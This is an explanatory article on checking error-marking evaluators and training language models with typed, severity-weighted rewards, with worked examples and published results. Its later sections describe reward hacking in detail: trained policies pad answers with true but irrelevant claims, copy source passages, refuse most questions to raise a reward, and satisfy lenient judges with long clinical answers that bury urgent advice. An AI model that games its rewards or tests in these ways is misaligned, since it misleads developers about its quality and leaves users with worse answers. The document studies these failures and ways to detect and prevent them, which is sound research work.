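Each check needs texts of the kind and length that the evaluator will judge. Results for translated sentences say little about long medical answers.

1. Have at least two qualified people annotate the same sample separately. Their agreement with each other is the standard for the evaluator. Keep these texts out of the prompt and the training data.
2. Calculate the share of errors found and the share of marks that were right, for each category and severity level. Do it once with any overlap counting as a match and once with a stricter rule.
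3. For errors that both the evaluator and a person found, compare the severity levels. Look especially for major or critical errors that the evaluator called minor.
4. Run the evaluator on texts in which several careful readers found nothing wrong. Even if it marks nothing in 60 of them, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 5%.
5. Insert one known error at a time at the beginning, middle and end of texts of several lengths. Do the same with deleted facts, because an evaluator that spots a wrong date may still miss an absent warning.
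6. Show people a mixture of the evaluator's marks and human marks without saying which is which, and ask whether each is a real error. This separates invented errors from real ones that the first annotators overlooked.
7. Show people some of the marked passages and explanations with the penalties hidden, and have them choose a severity level. Frequent differences from the evaluator's levels mean that its explanations don't account for its score.
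8. Score several systems with the evaluator and with people, and see whether the order is the same.

The results apply to one model with one prompt. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so evaluators should record the version and periodically repeat at least the checks that use clean texts and texts with inserted errors.

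## Training a model on typed and weighted errors

Once an evaluator has passed its checks, developers can use its marks to train a policy as well as to rank finished texts. For training, they first have to convert the error list into a form the training algorithm can use. The table shows four ways to do this and what information about Summary A each would give the algorithm. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time.

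| Route | What training receives about Summary A |
|---|---|
| A classifier for each category | Separate verdicts, such as "wrong fact" on the first and last sentences and "repetition" on the second footbridge sentence |
| A model that predicts the weighted score | One number for the whole text, −12 if the date counts once |
| Preference pairs | "B is better than A", or the opposite |
| Penalties on tokens | −5 on "13 March" in both places, −1 on the repeated sentence and the clumsy phrase |

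Classifiers keep the error categories separate, so developers can change the category weights without retraining the classifiers. A single score is simpler, but a low score for a 200-word summary doesn't identify which words are wrong, so training makes the whole summary less probable, including its correct sentences. The score is also less reliable for long answers. Huang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on these answers depends on where the error is.

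Token penalties assign blame to specific words, and they don't always need a reward model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) trains a translation model directly on MQM annotations. It lowers the probability of the words inside error spans and ignores the correct words that follow an error, because the translation before them already contains a mistake. This rule would leave most of Summary A unused, since its first error is in its first sentence. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023), which is about image descriptions, instead divides each text into good, bad and neutral chunks. It raises the probability of good chunks, lowers that of bad ones and ignores the neutral ones, so the model can still learn from a good sentence that follows a bad one.

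Neither method can penalize the missing ambulance diversion, because the policy wrote nothing about it. Penalizing an omission requires a reward for the whole text or a comparison with a text that includes the missing fact.

### A weight that reverses a preference pair

To build a preference pair, developers score two responses to the same prompt and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. Suppose they divide penalties by length, count A's wrong date once and multiply every omission by a category weight c. The penalties per 100 words are then

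A: (7 + 5c) / 2

B: 1 + 6c

The two are equal when c is 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Category weight for omissions | Summary A | Summary B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 4 | B |
| 0.71 | 5.3 | 5.3 | Tie |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | A |

At a weight of 0.7 the policy learns to write more like B, and at 0.72 it learns to write more like A. Choosing one of these weights over the other is hard to justify, yet the choice reverses the training label. If the date counts twice, the two texts tie at a weight of 1.43 instead. A dataset may contain thousands of such pairs, in which a long text gets a fact wrong and a short one leaves facts out, so the weight could determine whether the policy learns to write long or short summaries. Developers can reduce this problem by discarding any pair whose winner changes within the range of weights they consider reasonable.

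A plain label also doesn't record how much better the preferred text is. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, would treat a fatal dosing error and a clumsy phrase alike if each made its text lose the comparison. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) therefore combines the severity scores of a response's sentences into one score and uses it in DPO to prioritize critical errors.

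*Beyond Seeing* (2026) averages the available severity scores, so extra mild errors can make a response look less severe, as they did with the averaged harm scores for the bridge summaries. A response with no severity scores gets 0, even if a detector found errors in it. Summing the scores would avoid the first problem, but the result would again depend on length.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether marked errors train a model better than preferences that take annotators equally long to give. They first trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages, using 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered 2,853 more training questions. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task marked the errors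 and also compared four answers to each question. Marking and comparing each took about six minutes per question.

The workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but two workers agreed about relevance on 83% of sub-sentences, about facts on 92% of sentences and about completeness on 85% of answers. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, each with its own density (the size of the segment it judges).

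| Error category | Segment | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if not | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if not | 0.5 |
| Incomplete information | Whole answer | A number learned from pairs | 0.3 |

They built the pairs for the completeness reward model from the workers' corrections. They matched each part of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled, and did the same for four answers from the model. They preferred the model answers that missed less of the information in the corrected answer's matched sentences. They then trained the reward model on these pairs in the same way as an ordinary preference model.

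During training, the token at position t receives

r_t = Σ w_k R_k − β log(P(t) / P₀(t))

The sum covers every reward model k with a segment that ends at t. The reward model's weight is w_k, and R_k is its reward for the segment. P(t) is the probability the policy gives the token, and P₀(t) is the probability the original model gave it. The last term therefore penalizes drift from the original model, and β sets its strength. Most tokens receive only this last term. The PPO algorithm then updates the policy in limited steps.

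If we ignore drift and completeness, a summary gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 points for "The bridge will close on 13 March", which gives the wrong date. If the sentence continues with ", and cars must use the ring road", it has two relevant sub-sentences and gets 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it raises the total reward even though the date is still wrong.

In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, the model trained on error marks made fewer factual errors than the starting model or a model trained on preferences. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevance and repetition. Evaluators judged the error-trained model's answers more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

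The evidence for better answers overall is weaker. Workers preferred the error-trained model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%, and called 45% a tie. That is 61 wins to 49, which could easily happen by chance (P ≈ .3). The preference reward model was also a weak baseline, because it predicted only 57.2% of the workers' choices between answers, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model got 70.9% of its pairs right. Error marks seem easier to learn from at the same cost, but a better preference model might have narrowed the gap.

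A second experiment tested reward density alone, with toxicity as the only error category. One version of GPT-2 received a reward at the end of each text for being non-toxic. Another received a reward after every sentence, based on how much that sentence had changed the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the final reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in when they received rewards. The average worst toxicity among four samples was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, compared with 0.192 before training. Placing a reward close to the words that caused it can therefore help even when the total reward stays the same.

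### Changing the weights and removing a reward

Wu and colleagues then changed only the weight for relevance. The average answer length was 75 at a weight of 0.4, 99 at 0.3 and 110 at 0.2. From the highest weight to the lowest, the share of sentences that the factual reward model passed rose from 76% to 86%, and completeness rose too. But the share of sub-sentences that passed for relevance fell from 64% to 43%.

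The reward formula largely explains the lengths. A true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 for being true and loses the relevance weight for each sub-sentence. With one sub-sentence, it adds 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 points as the weight falls from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2. With two, it changes the reward by −0.3, −0.1 or 0.1, so this longer padding raises the reward only at the lowest weight.

The policy was also trained with each reward model removed in turn. The scores in the table come from the reward models themselves, applied to the policy's answers to questions set aside for development.

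| Reward models used | Average length | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| Without facts | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers, and the average length rose to 179 tokens, close to the 200-token limit. Every sentence that passed as factual then earned 0.5 points, even if it was useless. Without the factual model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented a lot of information. These results show that each of the three rewards limits bad behavior that the others allow, so a developer who adjusts the weight of one category should expect the others to change.

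Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text first and didn't check it for facts. Wu and colleagues therefore excluded sentences with only a relevance error from the factual reward model's training. But during policy training the model still scored every sentence, including irrelevant ones of the kind they had excluded. Such sentences weren't rare, since relevance errors made up 76% of all marked spans.

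Under the same rule, people measuring the final models' factual error rates left out sub-sentences marked only for relevance, so a false statement inside padding didn't count. The first question for bridge annotators is about contradictions, and their answers would give a factual reward model the label it needs.

Later work has used the same data to train on pairs with weighted categories. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, the category rewards set how strongly the policy should favour the preferred answer. For an overall preference with weight w and one category with weight 1 − w, the loss is

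−log σ((βL − (1 − w)D) / w)

L measures how much more the policy favours the preferred answer than the original model did. D is the preferred answer's category score minus the other answer's. The policy has to favour the preferred answer more strongly to reach the same loss when that answer is also more factual (D is positive), and less strongly when it is less factual.

This method used 9.4 GPU hours per model on the question-answering task, compared with 34 for reinforcement learning with several rewards, and reached better combinations of scores. However, Zhou and colleagues measured those scores with the trained reward models and had no people judge the answers, so the test would miss any kind of error that the factual reward model can't detect.

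### Severity levels on the words of a translation

Fine-Grained RLHF weights categories but not severity, so a wrong closing date and a wrong opening year would each deduct 0.5 points. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used severity levels instead of categories. The evaluator xCOMET marked each error in a translation as minor, major or critical, and a severity map assigned a reward to each level. Every word in a marked error received the reward for that error's level, and correct words received a separate reward.

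They tried five maps when training a translation model from English to French. COMET22 is an automatic quality score, and higher is better.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
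| MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

The model scored 86.01 before reinforcement learning, so only one of the five maps improved its score. MQM's weights, which suit comparing finished translations, had almost no effect as rewards. Ramos and colleagues attribute their map's success to its gradual steps between severity levels, since abrupt changes in reward can destabilize training.

That explanation doesn't fit all of the results. The reversed version of their map also doubles at each level and still ranks correct words highest, but it did no better than MQM. Positive rewards can't be the whole reason either, because reversed MQM has no negative values and did worst. The maps differ in sign, in scale and in where the largest step falls, so five results aren't enough to tell which difference mattered.

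The winning map would also be risky for summaries. A word in a critical error still earns 1 point, whereas leaving the word out earns nothing. A translator can't add much text without departing from the source, but a summarizer can often make its summary longer. If developers added up these rewards for the bridge summaries, A would get nearly twice as many points as B, mainly because it has twice as many words.

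The benefit of rewarding words instead of whole sentences also depended on the map. With Ramos and colleagues' own map, word-level training beat sentence-level training on COMET22 in every comparison they report. In English to German, for example, it scored 88.27, compared with 87.18 for training on the standard xCOMET sentence score and 87.10 for training on a sentence score based on xCOMET's error marks. With MQM's weights, however, word-level training scored 85.97 in English to French, slightly less than the 86.08 for training on a sentence score from error marks.

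COMET22 and xCOMET belong to the same family of metrics, so human judgments are a better test. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations from 0 to 100.

| Training | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Preference pairs chosen with xCOMET | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Sentence-level rewards | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Word-level rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 |

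Both kinds of reinforcement learning improved on supervised training, but neither was clearly better than the other. Training on preference pairs lowered the scores, although this was only one of several possible ways to build and use such pairs. In a second evaluation, with a stronger model and texts of more varied length, word-level rewards scored 82.6, 2.3 points more than sentence-level rewards, and the advantage was larger for longer inputs. This fits the toxicity experiment, since a single score for a longer text is spread over more words.

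Word-level training still depends on xCOMET to mark errors, but xCOMET missed most of the errors that experts found in Popov and colleagues' tests. Each word in a correct-looking mistake that xCOMET doesn't mark would receive the full 8 points.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems have adopted typed and severity-graded rewards, but this doesn't replicate the earlier comparisons. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models trained with an evaluator that lists errors and with Freitag and colleagues' MQM weights. The developers turned the marked errors into token-level rewards. They cite Ramos and colleagues' work as a model, but not their severity map.

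The training also used rewards for whole translations. From each of these rewards, the algorithm calculates an advantage, which is how much better a translation did than expected, and adds the token-level advantages to it. MQM's weights may work better in this combination than they did alone, because the whole-translation rewards already favour good translations, so the token penalties only have to mark where the errors are. But the model was trained on several rewards at once, so it's impossible to tell from its final quality how much the severity weights contributed.

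In medicine, developers have weighted errors by importance. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) trains a medical model with a penalty for unsupported atomic claims, which is larger for claims in the core diagnosis than for marginal ones. The model doesn't face the full penalty at first. The total reward has the general form

total = task reward + g × factuality penalty

where the penalty is negative and g rises along an S-shaped curve as the task reward improves. A model that reasons badly therefore learns to answer the medical question before it learns to avoid every unsupported statement. The price is that a bad answer's false claims cost less than a good answer's.

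*RadHiera* (2025) applies a severity-weighted reward to the Impression, the part of a radiology report that gives the main conclusions. A classifier identifies which conditions are mentioned in the generated report and in the reference report, and a mismatch on a dangerous condition, such as a collapsed lung, affects the reward more. The labels record only whether a condition is present, so this part of the reward wouldn't penalize a draft that put the collapsed lung on the wrong side.

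Two other clinical methods separate unsupported statements from missing ones but do not grade their severity. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) is the closer of the two to Fine-Grained RLHF.

A 2025 method rewards a model for making claims that the source supports and for covering the claims that a summary needs. Precision and recall improved on two clinical benchmarks, and GPT-5, used as an independent judge, found fewer omissions and hallucinations. The baseline was an instruction-tuned model without this training, so the results support claim-based rewards but don't show that they work better than using a single overall score as the reward.

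*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) builds its training preferences from revisions. A detector compares the medical concepts in a summary with those in the patient's record and flags unsupported or missing content. The model revises the summary until the detector finds no more hallucinations or the revisions reach a limit. Developers then train the model to prefer faithful summaries. The two versions should differ mainly in their facts, so the pair gives a clearer signal than A and B, which differ in length, repetition and omissions.

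Two recent studies, *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025), reuse Wu and colleagues' original reward models for question answering. Both studies combine models so that users can choose between competing goals. Their results can show that a new method balances these rewards better, but they can't independently confirm that the rewards measure good answers. Wu and colleagues chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with these reward models, because models trained on T5-large's mistakes might not recognize another system's mistakes.

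## How failures move to errors that cost little

When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the policy filled its answers with copied passages. Training makes higher-reward responses more probable, whether the policy has corrected an error or replaced it with one that carries a smaller penalty.

Summary A's wrong date adds 10 penalty points if both mentions count. A policy could avoid the penalty by copying dates more accurately, or by writing "The bridge will close in March" both times. That sentence is true, and none of the named categories covers vagueness. The vague wording would lower A's total from 17 to 7, level with B's, but residents still wouldn't know when to change their route. If annotators counted the missing day as one major omission, A's total would be 12, still 5 points lower than with the wrong date.

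### Paying for what someone can measure

Economists studied the same problem in wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks well. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers based on test scores. Its opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

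In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost that depends on all the efforts together. If pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, the worker chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus this cost. A simple version has two tasks with efforts t₁ and t₂. The worker maximises

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − (½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂)

Here a₁ is the pay for each unit of effort on the measured task, and a₂ is what a unit of effort on the unmeasured task is worth to the worker, for example in professional pride. The constant k, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort on one task makes the other more tiring. At the maximum, an extra unit of effort on either task is worth exactly what it costs:

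a₁ = t₁ + kt₂

a₂ = t₂ + kt₁

Solving for the unmeasured task gives

t₂ = (a₂ − ka₁) / (1 − k²)

Because a₁ has a minus sign, higher pay for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. With k at 0.5 and both a₁ and a₂ at 1, the worker puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If the employer doubles a₁, effort on the measured task rises to 2 and effort on the unmeasured task falls to 0, even though the worker cares about the unmeasured task as much as before.

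Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it, and that a fixed wage can even be best. They also point out that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the preferred one.

A language model doesn't get tired, so how easily it makes a change in training doesn't depend on effort. A change is easy if the model already makes it in some of its responses and if it takes little knowledge or skill, because training can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes. The model may neglect a quality that nobody measures, and it may even add new errors of a kind that nobody penalises, because they raise the reward.

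### True statements about something else

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long answers with fewer false claims. They used VeriScore, an automatic metric that extracts claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. If an answer makes T claims and the search results support S of them, then

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

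The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. J, which is meant to keep answers relevant, is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above the original model's and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The researchers varied the weights λ and μ and tested each version on six sets of prompts. They also used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
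|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and also produced more true claims per answer. However, GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more than half the time, a problem those two figures don't reveal. Chen and colleagues attribute this preference to the trained model including facts that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model identified Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

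Adding a reward for detail raised precision further and lowered the win rate to 36.9%, probably because general facts are plentiful and easy to get right. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. But when detail had ten times as much weight, the win rate fell below 50% again, even with the relevance term.

Preference pairs had the same problem. Chen and colleagues paired answers of similar length, one much more precise than the other. Training on these pairs raised precision to 67.8%, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

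No people checked these results. Also, the judge used for the relevance term answers nearly the same question as the judge in the final test, so some of the recovery may come from learning to win such comparisons. The researchers reduced this risk by using a small Llama model as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the test.

### Why the precision term pays for filler

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that the precision term also depends on the number of claims. If P is precision, or S / T, then

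S / (1 + T) = P × T / (1 + T)

The fraction T / (1 + T) approaches 1 as T grows, so when two answers are equally precise, the one with more claims gets the higher reward. This effect is small for long answers. At a precision of 70%, the term is 0.64 for ten claims and 0.68 for thirty.

True filler has a larger effect because it also raises precision. Suppose seven of an answer's ten claims are supported. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises the term from 7/11, or 0.64, to 12/16, or 0.75. Deleting the three unsupported claims would raise it to 7/8, or 0.88, but the policy would have to identify them first, while adding filler only requires claims that are easy to get right.

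In an extreme case from the reproduction, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It apologised for having no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer's precision term was 0.93. Its relevance term was 0, but that term could have added at most 0.1 to the score.

### Five factuality methods on the same test

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods on the same Llama model, including Chen and colleagues' method, and tested them on short questions and long answers. None significantly outperformed the untrained model, with two exceptions, both on biographies after irrelevant claims had been removed. A method called FAITH had higher precision, but its biographies averaged about three words. Chen and colleagues' method gained 0.017 on F1@K, but the gain was no longer significant with a slightly larger K.

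The reproduction isn't strong evidence against Chen and colleagues' method, because it ran for 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and updated only a small set of added parameters. It does support the analysis of the reward, which rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography.

After this training, 36% of the biographies contained at least one such claim. The rate was between 36% and 46% for the other methods that produced long answers, so there is no sign that this reward caused more padding than they did. The true rates are probably lower. Two annotators checked a sample of the automatic labels and, where they agreed, confirmed only 55% of the claims labelled irrelevant.

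Under another method, KnowRL, errors turned into refusals. For a short question, KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is 3p − 1, so declining has a higher average reward unless p is above two thirds. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 hard questions. It declined 93% of them, compared with 10% before training, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its published accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that measure excludes refusals.

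The incentive to refuse didn't always have this effect. When the researchers retrained KnowRL with the published settings, it declined only about 0.2% of the questions by the end. When they used a higher learning rate or skipped the preliminary supervised training, it declined nearly all of them. Supervised training had already made refusals rare, which presumably left few for the reward to reinforce. The reward formula therefore shows which changes would increase the reward, but not whether training will produce them.

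### Clinical advice with better scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies models trained on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, then gave it two scores on HealthBench. The coverage score uses the criteria written for each conversation. The appropriateness score uses the criteria that physicians agreed on across conversations, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. The model had trained on neither set of criteria, but its training criteria resembled the coverage criteria.

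With the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a verbose answer.

The paper's explanation fits the economic model. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same number of points, but the reminder is much easier to write. A policy that gets the decision wrong can make up the lost points by meeting a few easy criteria.

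The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the tests. For a question about pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, and an answer that triggers it earns none of the group's points. Training with these groups raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0.

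The table includes variants that the researchers used to test other explanations.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
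| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

The failure clauses may not add much. Without them, appropriateness was 34.5, a difference smaller than the variation between ProRubric's own training runs.

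### Length, the judge or the criteria

Length can't be the whole explanation, because ProRubric's answers are longer than those from the model trained under the halved limit and still more appropriate. But the test of length is incomplete, because even under the halved limit, answers averaged more than twice the length of the untrained model's. Among the trained models in the table, the one with the most appropriate answers also wrote the shortest, but its drift penalty prevented most of the gain in coverage. Nobody has yet tested a policy that keeps learning from the weighted sum while writing answers as short as the untrained model's.

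The result also doesn't depend on a single judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both coverage and appropriateness, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65). When judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. The size of the loss is less certain, because a model from the same family as the training judge measured it at 8 points instead of 28.

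These tests changed only the judge that evaluated the answers and kept the same judge for the rewards. The share of the physicians' criteria that the model related to the training judge marked as met but DeepSeek marked as unmet rose from 28% before training to about 45% after. The policy may therefore have learned to satisfy a lenient judge as well as to collect easy points.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared training judges. At regular intervals, it measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The stronger judge reduced the shift but didn't prevent it. Models that saw no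 rubric still preferred the untrained policy's answers, because the trained policy's were more complete but less correct, concise and relevant.

That study attributes the problem to criteria that omit important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, because grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Both explanations seem partly right. Under the weighted sum, adding one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping. Using ProRubric with the extra criterion raised it by 17.1 points but still left it 11 points below the untrained model's.

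The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the credit for duplicates and formatting, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness didn't improve. A heavier weight raises the reward for a difficult decision without making the decision easier, and the policy can still earn the remaining easy points. This was only one set of weights, so others might work better.

The drop also varies by subject. On a separate set of criteria, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

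### Reading the reward before training

Before training, developers can look for changes that carry little penalty. The same researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
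| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last row shows how much the score changes when nothing important does. Under the weighted sum, an answer that names one more item but drops its key advice would gain about 6 points if the two effects are additive. Grouping removes the reward for naming more items. But no version deducts much for dropping the key advice, so ProRubric still hardly penalises the failure its authors consider most serious.

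For the bridge summaries, developers could replace the closing date with "in March", delete the sentence about ambulances or add three true sentences about the history of the bridge. If any of these edits raises the reward, they should change how the reward is computed before training starts. This test covers only the edits developers think of, and a policy that writes thousands of responses may find others.

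### Annotating what the reward leaves out

Annotators should mark every category in the typology before and after training, including those with no weight in the reward. For the bridge policy, fewer wrong dates and more irrelevant sentences would be a warning even if the total penalty fell. Errors should be counted both per text and per hundred words, because padding lowers the per-hundred-word count. Amatya and colleagues similarly labelled each claim for relevance as well as support. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general requests.

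The old typology may lack a category for the new errors, because its designers based it on an earlier model's mistakes. Annotators therefore need the "other" category and its notes, and some readers should compare whole texts without seeing any list. These comparisons can be hard to interpret because judges can disagree. When judges compared ProRubric's medical answers with the untrained model's, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 80%.

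Annotators shouldn't know which texts came from the trained policy, and they should check samples from early in training. In a repeat of the clinical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. Someone who annotated only the final model's texts would learn about the problem too late to stop the run.

Developers can also hold some criteria out of training and use them only for testing. These should cover a different kind of failure from the training criteria. The coverage criteria weren't used in training either, but they mostly rewarded the same sort of content, so the padded answers scored better on them. Held-out criteria stop being independent once developers use them to choose between training runs, because the developers are then selecting for models that score well on them.

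Automatic warning signs cost less than annotation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* takes answers the policy writes when it can see the rubric, and compares the probabilities the policy assigns them with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap narrows as the policy absorbs the rubric. With a weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, at about the time the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. This method can't detect failures the rubric doesn't mention. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges known biases and tests whether an automated system can detect the resulting reward hacking from the policy's outputs. Because the biases are known, the detector's answers can be checked, but the biases of real judges may be harder to detect.

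### What the remedies leave open

The most direct remedy is to penalise the new error, as Chen and colleagues did with relevance. But errors that are still unlisted go unpenalised, and the judge has to apply each new criterion correctly. In the clinical study, the added appropriateness criterion mainly discouraged length. DeepSeek reviewed a sample of the training judge's verdicts on this criterion and rated 52% of the failures reported in the untrained model's answers as unwarranted.

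Grouping prevents easy points from offsetting a serious failure within a group, but the group scores are still added together. ProRubric's answers remained three times as long as the untrained model's. Grouping can also discourage useful breadth. On research questions where a good answer lists many methods, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores all responses to the same prompt on the remaining criteria. This makes a fixed template a less reliable way to earn points. But every criterion can still appear at some step, so none can serve as an independent test. Errors that no criterion mentions also still go unpenalized.

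Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weakening the incentive, and the closest equivalent is to penalize drift strongly or stop early. In the clinical study, a strong drift penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but reduced the gain in coverage to only 1.8 points.

Supervised training may avoid more of the problem. The clinical researchers also trained the model to imitate answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. Appropriateness rose from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. The researchers used the rubric to choose among finished answers, so the model had no opportunity to search for new ways to earn points. This training lowered scores by 5.7 points on medical exam questions and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions, so the loss moved to abilities that the rubric didn't measure.
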